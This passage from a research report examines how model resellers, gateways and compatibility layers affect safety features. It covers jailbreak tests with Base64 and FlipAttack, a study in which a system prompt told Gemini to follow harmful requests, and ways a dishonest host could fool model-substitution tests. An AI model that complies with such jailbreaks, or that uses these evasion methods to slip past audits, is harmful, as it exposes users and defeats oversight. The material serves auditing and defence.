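The doubling at A is a rise of only 0.02, equivalent to two more fully harmful answers over 100 requests. If every answer were either harmful or harmless, a tester would need roughly 1,100 requests to each service for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. GPT-5-mini also wasn't consistently more harmful at A, where it scored well below the official API under FlipAttack. The differences for DeepSeek-Chat were smaller and also went in both directions.

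Gemini's score fell much more, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better safeguards. Base64 and FlipAttack disguise the text of a request, so the model has to decode it before it can answer. A less capable model may fail to decode the request and so produce something useless, which the judge would score as harmless.

At all three resellers, Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy fell from 83.82% to about 37% on medical exam questions and by 40 to 43 percentage points on a legal reasoning test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model but switched off or cut back its reasoning to save money. This could also explain the lower harm scores. The resellers' version looked safer in the jailbreak tests, but a patient who asked it a medical question would be worse off.

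### Which model was answering?

The team checked the models' identities with a fingerprinting program called LLMmap. It sends a model a chosen set of questions, measures how far the answers are from those of known models (60 in this audit), and picks the closest as the match.

The team ran this test on eight models at each of the three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one service). Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were over 25% further from the reference than the official API's.

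Some of the mismatches look like cost-cutting. At H, the model offered as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and the one offered as DeepSeek-Chat matched Google's Gemma 2 9B. If the first match is right, requests for GPT-4o-mini never reached OpenAI, so users got neither OpenAI's server-side checks nor its model's safety training.

Other mismatches don't fit that explanation. H's GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and A's GPT-4o-mini matched the more expensive GPT-4o. The model that A and E sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, which has 9 billion weights, yet its accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5's. A model that small should have done far worse. Fingerprinting may have misidentified the substitute, or the resellers may have sent different requests to different models.

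The team measured LLMmap's error rate on six of their own endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that secretly used another. LLMmap wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint in 3% of trials and missed a substitution in 5%. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 genuine endpoints would average fewer than one false alarm, so false alarms can't account for 11 failures. But the trial was easier than the real audit, because all three substitutes were among the 60 models LLMmap can identify. A reseller might use a model outside that list, or add instructions that change the answers.

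Across the 24 endpoints, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price and how much accuracy its customers lost.

### Did one-api and new-api make the resellers less safe?

Eleven of the 17 services ran on open-source gateway software, mainly one-api and new-api. Both projects leave Gemini's adjustable filters off by default, but the Gemini scores are not evidence that the software made these resellers less safe.

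Gemini-2.5-flash scored as less harmful at all three resellers the team tested than through Google's own API, with every technique and on both sets of requests. Of the three, only E runs on new-api, while A and H use neither project. If new-api's default had made Gemini more harmful, E should have had higher harmfulness scores than Google's API, and probably higher than A and H too. E's FlipAttack scores were almost the same as those of A and H, and well below Google's.

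Gemini's default filter setting probably made no difference to this comparison. In 2025, Google already left the adjustable filters off by default on its newer stable models, so the official API would not have applied them unless the team had turned them on. A Gemini setting also could not affect the scores of GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-Chat.

The gateways' defaults could still matter for apps that need a strict filter or use older Gemini models. A proper test would send identical requests through two copies of new-api that use the same Gemini account and model version and differ only in the filter setting. One copy's filter would have to be strict enough to block some of the requests.

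### Hosts and gateways with named models

Anyone with suitable computers can host an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists several ways these hosts differ, including their safety wrappers and their use of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory.

OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, lists the hosts that offer each open-weight model and lets developers choose among them. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) checked 96 endpoints there, covering 13 models, and found that 92 matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one was sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4, one appeared to be the right model with its reasoning turned off, and two remain unresolved.

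The evidence that this endpoint served Gemma 4 instead of Llama 4 Maverick is strong. When Parikh asked the model its name, it answered Gemma 4 in two of three tries. Token counts also pointed to Gemma, since models divide text into tokens differently. The endpoint billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as Gemma's own hosts, whereas the counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

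Developers could have received the wrong model without choosing that host. When Parikh let OpenRouter pick the host, four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick came back with Gemma's token counts. If the homework app had also let OpenRouter pick, two students asking the same question could have received answers from models with different safety training.

Hosts may also add text to a request. For identical messages, 19 of 95 endpoints billed for more input tokens than usual for their model, which suggests extra instructions or a different chat template. Fifteen of the 19 still matched their advertised model. The added text could make the model more or less safe, but the billing data show only its length.

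*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways and found more uneven results. The researchers asked 55 questions five times each and trained a classifier to recognise each model's replies. It recognised 97% of GPT-5's replies from the official API. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share of replies it recognised ranged from 13% to 97%, with five gateways at 89% or above. An unrecognised reply doesn't prove that a gateway used another model, because altered settings could also confuse the classifier.

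One of Lin and colleagues' tests bears on safety, although they didn't measure it directly. They gave GPT-4o an identity and a user preference early in a 25-turn conversation, updated the preference midway, and later asked for both. The model passed the check at turn 24 in all five runs through OpenAI, but in only one through one of the gateways. The researchers suspect that the gateway used a weaker model or silently discarded older messages. A gateway that discards older messages could also discard a safety rule given at the start of a conversation.

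### One Gemini model, two routes

A model with the same version label can behave less safely through one provider than through another. In June 2026, one researcher sent 100 harmful requests from AdvBench to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through OpenRouter and, at the same time, through Google's API. The system prompt told the model to follow even harmful instructions, so the experiment tested whether it would refuse a hostile developer, not how it behaves in ordinary use. Eleven AI models graded the replies. Their median verdict was that 57% of the replies through OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% of the 99 gradable replies through Google's API.

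The two routes gave similar results on the most dangerous requests. Of 14 requests about things like explosives and poisoning, the model complied with two through OpenRouter and one through Google. The gap came almost entirely from the other 85 requests, on topics such as fraud and hacking, where it complied with 55 through OpenRouter and 5 through Google. These counts use a simpler measure that includes only replies explicitly marked as accepting the request. It undercounts compliance through Google, because most of the replies through Google lacked any mark.

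OpenRouter can reach Gemini through two Google services, which it labels Vertex (Google's cloud platform) and AI Studio. When the researcher tested each one separately on 23 June, Gemini accepted 27 of 100 requests through Vertex and 2 of 100 through AI Studio, although both reported the same dated version. Google's own API still accepted only 3 of 100 with the adjustable filters explicitly turned off, so those filters were not the reason it was stricter.

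A hidden instruction might explain why the model behaved differently through Google's own API and through Vertex. In 139 of 190 refusals through Google's own API, the model cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the researcher's prompt. It never did this through Vertex. The model could have invented the rule, but Google may also add such an instruction to requests through its own API and not through Vertex. If so, a gateway could lose a protection by using Vertex, even though both are official services.

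The results also changed over time. In five tests over 12 days, the number of requests accepted through OpenRouter was 57, 57, 35, 39 and 19, with the same version label throughout. Each figure comes from a single run, and 36 of the 100 decisions changed between the first two runs even though the total didn't. To check the method, the researcher compared OpenRouter with itself and found no gap (19 of 100 against 16 of 83).

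This experiment covers only one preview model and one gateway, so it can't show how common such gaps are. Only OpenRouter's labels identify the two services behind the gateway. Still, the results show that the gateway can be the less safe route to Gemini, while Zhang and colleagues' scores suggest the opposite for the three resellers.

### Connecting a safety evaluation to a live model

Developers often rely on a provider's published safety results when they choose a model. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examines whether the public can connect those results to the system that answers requests. The researchers reviewed documentation from seven companies that develop models and six that host them. None of the 13 provided all three things an outsider would need: a version label for the model the company tested,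 an API label showing which version is running, and a clear account of when a change leads to a new evaluation.

The researchers also ran four limited tests of live systems. In one, DeepSeek V3 behaved differently from one endpoint to another. In others, behavior differed between languages within a single service or changed over 30 days of repeated requests. Because the companies didn't tie these systems to a tested version, the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the weights, a filter, an added prompt or something else. The tests illustrate the problem but don't estimate how often it affects users.

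*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a separate review of nine providers and seven hosts, reached a similar result. All nine providers offered some kind of version label, and seven published measured safety results. But an outsider couldn't trace an API reply from any of the nine to the evaluation of the exact model that produced it. Six of the seven hosts met three of four transparency criteria, with gaps mainly in what they disclosed about quantization and changes made by the original provider.

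Even an honest reseller can supply a different model from the one a developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek had used the name `deepseek-chat` for several successive model versions since May 2024. A reseller that forwarded every request unchanged would pass those model changes on to its customers. Only two of the nine providers published a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to.

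Independent testing may also carry a legal risk. Six of the nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or barred some competitive uses, which might discourage outside testing.

### How far statistical tests can detect a substitute

Some tests try to name the model, as LLMmap does. Parikh's version uses one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell". Most models might say "lavender", but one that says "petrichor" tends to say it again. For each known model, the program estimates the probability of an answer as:

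(times the model gave that answer + 0.1) ÷ (times asked + 0.1 × number of different answers recorded)

Suppose one model said "petrichor" in six of eight earlier trials, a second model never did, and the records contain 20 different answers. The formula gives 6.1 ÷ 10 = 0.61 for the first model and 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01 for the second, so a single "petrichor" favours the first by 61 to 1. Adding 0.1 to each count stops one unexpected answer from ruling a model out. The program combines the evidence from all the questions. With 40 answers, it picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases.

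A hidden system prompt makes it harder to identify the model. Even "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and giving the model a made-up name and personality lowered it by 9 to 16. The program also can only select from a fixed set of models, so it labels any model outside that set as its closest relative within it.

Other tests check whether replies from two services differ more than chance would produce, without identifying the model behind either. According to Parikh, one such test, Model Equality Testing, found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's own weights. In a trial by Zhang and colleagues with known substitute models, the test missed 18.67% of the substitutes and wrongly flagged 4.67% of the endpoints serving the advertised model.

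| Test | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Answers from known models | Can misidentify a model it doesn't know |
| One-word answers | Answers from known models | Less accurate if the host adds a prompt |
| Model Equality Testing | Replies from a trusted source | Can miss a close substitute |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A genuine copy of the model | Doesn't work for models with secret weights |

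*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the last test. It can detect quantization and harmful fine-tuning as well as complete substitution, and its questions are hard for a dishonest host to recognise. But the tester has to run a genuine copy of the model, which is possible for Llama but not for GPT-5, because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

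Added prompts also cause false alarms. Parikh cites experiments in which a hidden prompt made Model Equality Testing reject a model that had not been substituted 67% of the time, and the rank-based test 53% of the time. The prompt had changed the model's answers, but a developer who took the result as proof of a substituted model would have been wrong.

A careful host can hide a model substitution in several ways. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that text-based tests need many queries and fail against subtle substitutions. Methods that use token probabilities do no better, because those probabilities vary from run to run on real servers. A host could also recognise a public set of test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The tests are therefore most useful for catching crude substitutions, such as Gemma sold as Llama, and a pass is weaker evidence than a failure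 with a specific, confirmed match to another model.

Even a perfect identity test wouldn't settle whether a service is safe. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers, yet Model Equality Testing distinguished each reseller's replies to harmful requests from Google's. Neither test shows which service gives more harmful answers. Someone has to read or grade the answers to find out, and include harmless requests too, so that a model too weak to answer anything isn't mistaken for a safe one.

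### Hosts that sell models without safeguards

Some hosts openly sell access to models with their safeguards removed. These hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so existing programs need few changes to use them. Developers know what they are buying, so the loss of safeguards is deliberate. An identity test would find no mismatch, because the seller describes the model accurately.

Users of the developer's app may not know this, and any remaining protection for them has to come from the host or the developer.

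## How fast do safety features follow capabilities?

In most cases with usable dates, the safety feature reached a port later than the capability. The delay ranged from zero to more than two and a half years, and the longest seems to be ongoing. These dates come from a handful of packages, nearly all for Google's Gemini API, so they can't show what is typical.

### Lag, retention and unfinished waits

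Lag is the time from a provider's release of a feature to working support in a port. Retention is the share of ports that have the safety feature on a given date, divided by the share that have the capability. If 80 of 100 ports can send images to a model and 40 can send images to a moderation endpoint, retention is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 50%. Retention rises as ports add the safety feature and falls if new ports launch with only the capability, so a retention figure is hard to interpret without its date.

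A safety feature counts as supported only if it works. An early-2025 copy of Google's *OpenAI compatibility* reference page lists OpenAI's `user` field for chat requests but describes it as "Not used, only for compatibility with the SDK." A researcher who checked only field names would count this end-user identifier as supported even though Google ignored it.

Ports that still lack a feature also have to stay in the calculation. Suppose a provider releases a safety setting and a researcher follows five ports for 300 days:

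| Port | Day it added the setting |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 20 |
| C | 60 |
| D | Not by day 300 |
| E | Not by day 300 |

The average wait across all five ports is at least (10 + 20 + 60 + 300 + 300) ÷ 5 = 138 days, because D and E have each gone at least 300 days without supporting the setting. The median (the middle value) is 60 days, compared with 20 if D and E are left out. Averaging only the three finished waits gives 30 days, which understates the delay and would stay the same no matter how many more ports never supported the setting.

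Sometimes a researcher loses track of a port before its safety feature arrives. If nobody checked E after day 40, we know only that its wait exceeded 40 days. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each port for as long as someone was watching it. Four of five ports still lacked the feature after day 10, three of the remaining four after day 20, and one of the two still under observation after day 60. Multiplying these fractions gives 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.30, so an estimated 30% of ports wait longer than 60 days. Leaving E out altogether would give 25%.

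### Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint

The longest documented wait is on a port that Google runs itself. Google launched the Gemini API with safety settings on 13 December 2023. On 8 November 2024 it opened an endpoint that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so developers can keep their OpenAI library and change three lines of code. Chat reached this port 331 days after it reached Google's own API.

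| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Google launches the Gemini API, with safety settings |
| 8 November 2024 | Google opens the OpenAI-compatible endpoint |
| Early 2025 | Google's reference page has no safety field for chat |
| By May 2025 | Google's guide lists `safety_settings`, and users report that it fails |
| 17 June 2025 or later | The Chinese guide still lists the field |
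| 2 September 2026 or later | The English guide lists the field for images only |

According to the guide, developers were to put Gemini's extra options in a field called `extra_body`. On Google's developer forum, Ezio_Auditore reported in *How to set safety_settings via OpenAI API?* that the endpoint had rejected every version they tried. Another developer posted the error in *How to specify SafetySettings via OpenAI Python SDK*. Google's server had returned code 400 (invalid request), with a message that `safety_settings` was an unknown name.

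A third developer, aliencaoao, asked in *Safety_settings not working when using OpenAI compatibility extra body* whether the guide was wrong or the feature was inactive. Google replied that the feature was "not implemented yet" and apologised for the documentation. Correcting the documentation took time. A copy of the Chinese version, Google's *OpenAI 兼容性*, still listed the field alongside sample code for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out on 17 June 2025. A later forum post, *Safety_settings still doen't work in OpenAI API Compatibility Layer?*, complained that a Google developer had promised a fix in May and again in July, but nothing had changed.

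A developer who asked the endpoint for a strict filter got an error instead of an unfiltered reply. But the easiest way to clear the error was to delete the setting, and then Google's default applied.

The developers who posted their settings mostly wanted weaker filters. aliencaoao had set four of five categories to `BLOCK_NONE` and kept a medium filter only for sexual content. The developer who posted the error message had set all four of their categories to `BLOCK_NONE` because Gemini 2.5 models were blocking almost every request, though no prompt was abusive or violent. The missing feature left these users with more filtering than they wanted, so the delay was not simply a loss of protection.

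Gemini's safety filters are now off by default on newer models, so a developer who can't send a safety setting can't turn them on. Google's current English guide, *OpenAI compatibility*, lists `safety_settings` only for generating images, with `BLOCK_NONE` as the sample value. For chat, it lists two other Gemini options, one for reusing stored text and one for controlling how much the model reasons. The developer of a homework app that used Gemini's OpenAI-compatible endpoint would therefore have no documented way to ask for a stricter filter. They could switch to Google's own API, which Google recommends to anyone not already using OpenAI's libraries.

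The endpoint silently ignores any image parameter that the guide doesn't list, so a request with a misspelled safety field might still produce an ordinary picture.

The guide's sample code uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released on 2 September 2026. By then, the Gemini API had offered safety settings for 994 days, and the OpenAI-compatible endpoint had been open for 663 days. Google added batch processing, which runs many requests together in the background, to the endpoint much faster. It launched batch processing on 7 July 2025 and the OpenAI-compatible version 65 days later.

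Batch processing was probably easier to add than Gemini's filter levels, because OpenAI's format already had a place for it but has no field for filter levels. But the format alone doesn't explain the delay. It also had no fields for the stored-text and reasoning options, and Google made both work through `extra_body`.

VM-X's *Google Gemini*, an undated page from a third-party gateway, suggests that the setting may work after all. It describes a way to pass safety settings for requests through Google's compatible endpoint, but it conflicts with Google's replies on the forum. A developer could check by sending a prompt that Google's own API blocks at the strictest level and seeing whether the compatible endpoint blocks it too.

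When an app asks Gemini to search the web through VM-X's gateway, the gateway switches to Google's native library because the compatible endpoint can't handle the search tool. VM-X doesn't support safety settings on that route, so developers lose the filter setting when they turn on web search. VM-X also doesn't pass on Google's safety ratings. It reports only two reasons for a reply ending, a normal stop or a tool call, so an app can't tell from that field whether a filter cut the reply short. VM-X's maintainers plan to extend the route later.

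### Matched release dates

It is fairer to compare a new safety parameter with a capability parameter released at the same time than with a new model. Many libraries accept a model's name as ordinary text, so developers can often use a new model on the day it comes out, while a new parameter may need new code.

On 24 September 2024, Google released a filter category called civic integrity, which covered elections, and two settings that discourage a model from repeating itself, `frequencyPenalty` and `presencePenalty`. Google added all three to its low-level Python client in the same code change. NewReleases' *github googleapis/google-cloud-python google-ai-generativelanguage-v0.6.10* (2024) dates that version to 23 September, a day before the official announcement, so neither the capability nor the safety feature lagged.

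In the JavaScript library, by contrast, Google announced the repetition settings on 24 September 2024 but didn't add the civic integrity category to the code until 26 February 2025, 155 days later. The change, Google's *feat(enums.ts): add HARM_CATEGORY_CIVIC_INTEGRITY* (2025), adds one line to the library's list of categories and some documentation, so technical difficulty can't account for the delay. Akumelion, in *Google Gen AI SDK for JavaScript*, complained that the category didn't work and that Google had stopped developing the library after version 0.21.0, which came out on 3 October 2024. Google was preparing a replacement library, so the delay more likely came from neglect of the old one than from a decision about safety.

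The JavaScript library did not list the election filter's category until after the US presidential election on 5 November 2024 and the German federal election on 23 February 2025. Developers might have been able to use the filter earlier by typing the category's name as plain text, but only if they knew the category existed. Google Cloud has since deprecated the category and no longer supports the filter.

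Google's higher-level Python library also seems to have lagged. TomToms55 (2024) asked for the new category in *HARM_CATEGORY_CIVIC_INTEGRITY* on 10 October 2024. If the library lacked it, one of these three Google libraries had the filter category that day and all three had the repetition settings, so retention was 33%. This figure only illustrates the calculation, because it covers just three libraries, all from one company.

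The start date is slightly uncertain because one user in the forum thread *New safety category "civic integrity"?* saw the category in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models, before the API returned any ratings for it. An error of a few days would make little difference to a 155-day wait.

Delays can add up when one library depends on another. LangChain.js, a popular toolkit for building AI apps, uses Google's JavaScript library to reach Gemini. On 10 March 2025, 12 days after Google added the category, hongkongkiwi (2025, *Update Google Generative AI to >= 0.24.0*) asked LangChain's maintainers to adopt a newer version of Google's library. They did so in version 0.1.12. LangChain's users therefore waited at least 167 days, 155 of them before Google added the category.

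The dates for Vercel's AI SDK are less exact. Its list of changes, AI SDK's *@ai-sdk/google*, is undated, but some entries name Gemini models whose release dates are known. Vercel added a safety setting option in version 0.0.18, four versions after it added Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google released on 10 May 2024. The safety option therefore arrived at least 149 days after Google launched safety settings. Chat support took at most 132 days, because the package could already reach Gemini on 23 April 2024, according to a record from Socket, a company that checks software packages for security problems.

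Vercel's package also gained the `OFF` threshold later than the repetition settings, but this second delay had the opposite effect on safety because `OFF` only lets developers weaken the filters. Google's Python client added both in the same change on 23 September 2024. Vercel's developers added the repetition settings in version 0.0.52 but didn't accept `OFF` until an early test version of 2.0.0, written after 25 March 2025.

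| Port | Feature | Provider released it | Port supported it | Lag in days | Source for the port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's compatible endpoint | Gemini chat | 13 Dec 2023 | 8 Nov 2024 | 331 | Google |
| Google's compatible endpoint | Batch processing | 7 July 2025 | 10 Sept 2025 | 65 | Google |
| Google's compatible endpoint | Safety settings for chat | 13 Dec 2023 | Not documented by 2 Sept 2026 | At least 994 | Google |
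| Google's low-level Python client | Repetition settings | 24 Sept 2024 | 23 Sept 2024 | 0 | NewReleases |
| Google's low-level Python client | Civic integrity filter | 24 Sept 2024 | 23 Sept 2024 | 0 | NewReleases |
| Google's JavaScript library | Repetition settings | 24 Sept 2024 | 24 Sept 2024 | 0 | Google |
| Google's JavaScript library | Civic integrity filter | 24 Sept 2024 | 26 Feb 2025 | 155 | Google |
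| LangChain.js | Civic integrity filter | 24 Sept 2024 | After 10 March 2025 | At least 167 | hongkongkiwi |
| Vercel's AI SDK | Gemini chat | 13 Dec 2023 | By 23 April 2024 | At most 132 | Socket |
| Vercel's AI SDK | Safety settings | 13 Dec 2023 | After 10 May 2024 | At least 149 | AI SDK |
| Vercel's AI SDK | `OFF` threshold | 23 Sept 2024 | After 25 March 2025 | At least 183 | AI SDK |

LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to documents, could also use Gemini before a contributor proposed *Added safety_settings parameter for gemini* in response to an earlier request, but no usable dates are available.

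OpenAI's features had similar delays of at least 11 months for image moderation in Go OpenAI and two to six months for moderation scores in OpenAI's own Java library.

### Repairs to translation libraries

In their audit of translation software, Liu and colleagues tested ten translators on a wider set of 170 requests, then repeated the tests on the projects' source code as it stood on 11 October 2026. Of the 2,745 translations they had flagged for changing a conversation, 2,630 (95.8%) were still flagged. When they excluded changes that the software warns about, the rate was 91.8% for libraries and 100% for gateways.

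These figures may make the maintainers look slower than they are, because little time had passed. The LiteLLM version in the first test included a change merged on 17 September, so that version was at most 24 days old when the researchers looked again. The same study's history of LiteLLM is better evidence that faults last. In each of 50 releases, from 1.52.16 to 1.104.0, the library altered at least 31 of the 51 requests in the main test when translating them for OpenAI.

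The researchers also reported 26 issues to the projects' maintainers. By 15 October 2026, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Issues |
|---|---|
| Fixed, and confirmed by a new test | 7 |
| Partly fixed | 1 |
| Closed without a reply | 1 |
| Still open | 17 |

The researchers filed all 26 issues in October, so none had been open for more than about two weeks. Maintainers fixed seven in that time, which is fairly quick. LLM-Rosetta's maintainers fixed three, CLIProxyAPI's fixed two, and Vercel's and Bifrost's fixed one each. The 17 open issues are still pending and have not been refused.

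Neither set of figures measures how long safety features lag behind capabilities. Most of the flagged changes don't involve a safety feature. One mistake in the code can also alter hundreds of test requests, so the 2,745 flagged translations come from far fewer than 2,745 faults. The measured time starts when the researchers ran a test or filed a report, not when a provider released a feature, so an end-user identifier could have been missing for a year before anyone checked. The study's list of reported faults shows no report for dropped identifiers.

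The lag can be measured in one case from the study. Anthropic introduced mid-conversation system messages on 28 May 2026. On 17 September, 112 days later, LiteLLM's maintainers merged code to handle them in Chat Completions requests. That code demotes them to user messages, so developers still lacked working support.

### Why there is no overall figure

There appears to be no published estimate of lag or retention across the whole ecosystem. Documented lags range from zero to at least 994 days for safety features, and from zero to 331 days for the capabilities paired with them. An average of either set would be misleading because several lags are known only as minimums and the packages are not a random sample.

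Most of these cases came to light because someone complained, and people rarely complain when maintainers add a safety setting promptly, so the sample favours long delays. It probably also misses some of the longest delays, because a small library may never support a safety feature and none of its users may notice. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

A researcher could avoid both problems by drawing ports at random from a package index before looking at their safety features. They would check each port on fixed dates for two features released together, such as the repetition settings and the civic integrity filter, and record any missing feature as not yet ported.

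The examples may also be unusual because many developers wanted the missing settings to loosen a filter. Akumelion, like the developers who complained about the compatible endpoint, was trying to set `BLOCK_NONE`. Such complaints gave maintainers a reason to act. An end-user identifier has no effect that developers would notice day to day, so fewer people are likely to ask for it, and it could lag longer than any of these settings.

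## What keeps a safety feature attached to a ported model?

Some ports give an app more protection than the provider's own API does. OpenAI leaves moderation to the developer's code, but a developer who uses a GPT model through Microsoft's cloud gets a content filter by default. Safety features survive porting best when a server applies them to every request and developers need permission to turn them off. Better tests, contracts and laws can also help, but they depend more on the people who write and run the port.

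### Filters that hosts and gateways add

Microsoft sells access to AI models through its Foundry service. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default filter checks prompts and replies for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks anything it rates medium or high. Customers can choose a stricter or looser level, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off, even partly. In December 2025, only "managed" customers could apply for approval, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones.

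A developer could still loosen the filter by mistake. In its newer guide, Microsoft describes "Low" as the least restrictive setting and "High" as the most restrictive. But "Low" flags all content of low severity or above, while "High" flags only the most severe content. The developer of the homework app might choose "High" to protect students but get the weakest filter available without approval.

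Whether the default filter applies also depends on the model. It covers models that Microsoft sells, but in May 2026 Microsoft warned that Foundry had no built-in content filter for Claude and told customers to set up their own. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that the company runs Claude on Foundry and reviews content that its own safety systems flag. If the homework app switched from a GPT model to Claude within one Foundry account, it would gain Anthropic's protections but lose Microsoft's filter.

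Amazon's Bedrock service applies its configurable filter, called a guardrail, only after a customer creates one. AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* lists the guardrail's identifier as an optional part of a request, so a gateway could drop the identifier and the request would still work. Amazon also runs its own abuse detection. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, if Amazon finds apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, it may block the request and report it to the authorities.

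Salesforce, which makes business software, automatically scores the replies that language models send through its Models API for toxicity. *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* describes a flag for toxic content and a score from 0 to 1 for each category. Developers don't need a separate moderation call, but their code still has to act on the flag.

Google's extra check on images sent to Claude blocks requests, but an app can miss the block. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows that a blocked request returns HTTP code 200, which normally means success, so the app has to look inside the reply for the reason.

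Gateways with built-in screening tend to leave its setup to the operator. A guardrail in Redpanda's gateway does nothing until the operator attaches it to a model provider, and agentgateway's operators configure screening for each model. The guide *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar setup for a gateway called AISIX. Cloud APIM lets operators use OpenAI's or Mistral's moderation models to check traffic to any provider.

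| Port | Protection | On by default? | Who can turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, models Microsoft sells | Content filter at medium | Yes | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Microsoft Foundry, Claude | No built-in Microsoft filter (May 2026) | No | Whoever sets one up |
| Amazon Bedrock | Guardrail | No | The developer, unless an administrator enforces it |
| Amazon Bedrock | Detection of child abuse images | Yes | No documented option for customers |
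| Salesforce Models API | Toxicity scores | Yes | No documented option for customers |
| Google Cloud, Claude | Child abuse classifier for input images | Yes | No documented option for customers |
| Redpanda, agentgateway, AISIX, Cloud APIM | Screening at the gateway | No | The gateway's operator |

### Controls that don't depend on the request

Since April 2026, companies that use Bedrock have been able to stop a port from dropping their guardrail. An administrator chooses a guardrail, and Amazon's servers apply it to every model request from the company's accounts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*). A wrapper therefore can't remove the filter by leaving out the guardrail field. If the request names another guardrail, Amazon applies both and uses the stricter setting where they overlap.

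An administrator can still leave gaps. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a preview guide, tells administrators to repeat the setup in every region where they want enforcement, so an app that moves its requests to a region without that setup could lose the guardrail. A separate setting controls whether callers can mark only part of a prompt for checking. The guide recommends `ignore`, which stops callers from using these marks to bypass the filter, but its sample policy uses `honor`.

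Microsoft lets organisations require minimum guardrails in a similar way. Model providers could do the same for their adjustable filters. If Google let developers store a minimum Gemini filter level in their accounts, a wrapper that sent `BLOCK_NONE` with a developer's key couldn't set the filter below that minimum. This wouldn't help a reseller's customers, because their requests arrive under the reseller's account.

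Server-side enforcement costs money, and some forms of it reduce privacy. Amazon charges for each enforced guardrail. To detect abuse, it keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, for up to 30 days, though some customers qualify for an exemption. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner saying that a big Dutch bank did not allow Claude through Foundry because of how it handled data. Foundry had no European data zone for Claude, and content that Anthropic's safeguards flagged could leave Microsoft's cloud for review. The bank may have objected more to the data's location than to the safeguards.

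The case for this remedy is strongest when safety features are lost by accident. It does less against a host that wants to remove them. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing deployed AI models and found that 15 had a working commercial basis, but only if the company running the model cooperates.

### Rejecting requests and testing translators

Safety features that need a request field can survive translation if the translator rejects requests it can't fully translate, as Portkey and version 7 of Vercel's AI SDK did in some tests. Liu and colleagues recommend that translators keep information whenever the target has a place for it, and otherwise reject the request or warn the caller. Rejection is better for safety settings because a warning in a server log may go unread for months.

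Some hosts already return an error when a required safety feature is unavailable. Microsoft, which lets developers name a custom filter in each request, does so if no filter with that name exists. Amazon does so when a company enforces a guardrail on a model that doesn't support guardrails.

An error can stop an app from working, and developers under pressure may then delete the setting that caused it. That was the easiest fix when Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint rejected safety settings. A useful error message would name the setting and suggest another route that supports it. The translator could also let developers who don't need the setting explicitly choose to continue without it.

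The same choice arises when a gateway's screening service fails. AISIX documents both fail-open handling, which lets unscreened text through, and fail-closed handling, which blocks it. A children's app should probably stop until screening returns. For a tool that searches hospital records, an outage might do more harm than a few unscreened replies.

Maintainers can't reject a loss they don't know about, so translators also need shared conformance tests. Before releasing a new version, each project would run a set of sample requests with rules for what the translation must preserve. For the homework app, one test could send the strictest Gemini filter level and a student's identifier, then check that each arrives intact in Google's or OpenAI's format if that format has a field for it.

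Liu and colleagues' full set of 4,998 request tests takes 11 seconds to run. Their rules covered 99 of 125 translation faults that users had reported publicly, mostly in LiteLLM. Tests should check replies as well as requests, because a reply may contain the refusal or filter warning that an app needs. Reply faults were also more often silent, at 62–67% of those reported, compared with about 35% of request faults.

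Writing the tests is harder. Liu and colleagues found 17 cases where providers' documentation was contradictory or didn't specify how to convert something between formats. They settled 13 by testing Gemini directly. Providers would have to settle the other four, and someone would have to add tests for safety settings, which the main suite didn't cover. Liu and colleagues haven't yet tried their checker in projects' routine automated testing, so its effect on new releases is unknown.

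Providers could give maintainers a reason to run the tests. OpenAI, for example, could require each new version of a community library to pass them before listing it. This would take volunteers some time but help developers choose a library.

### Examples, version labels and vetting

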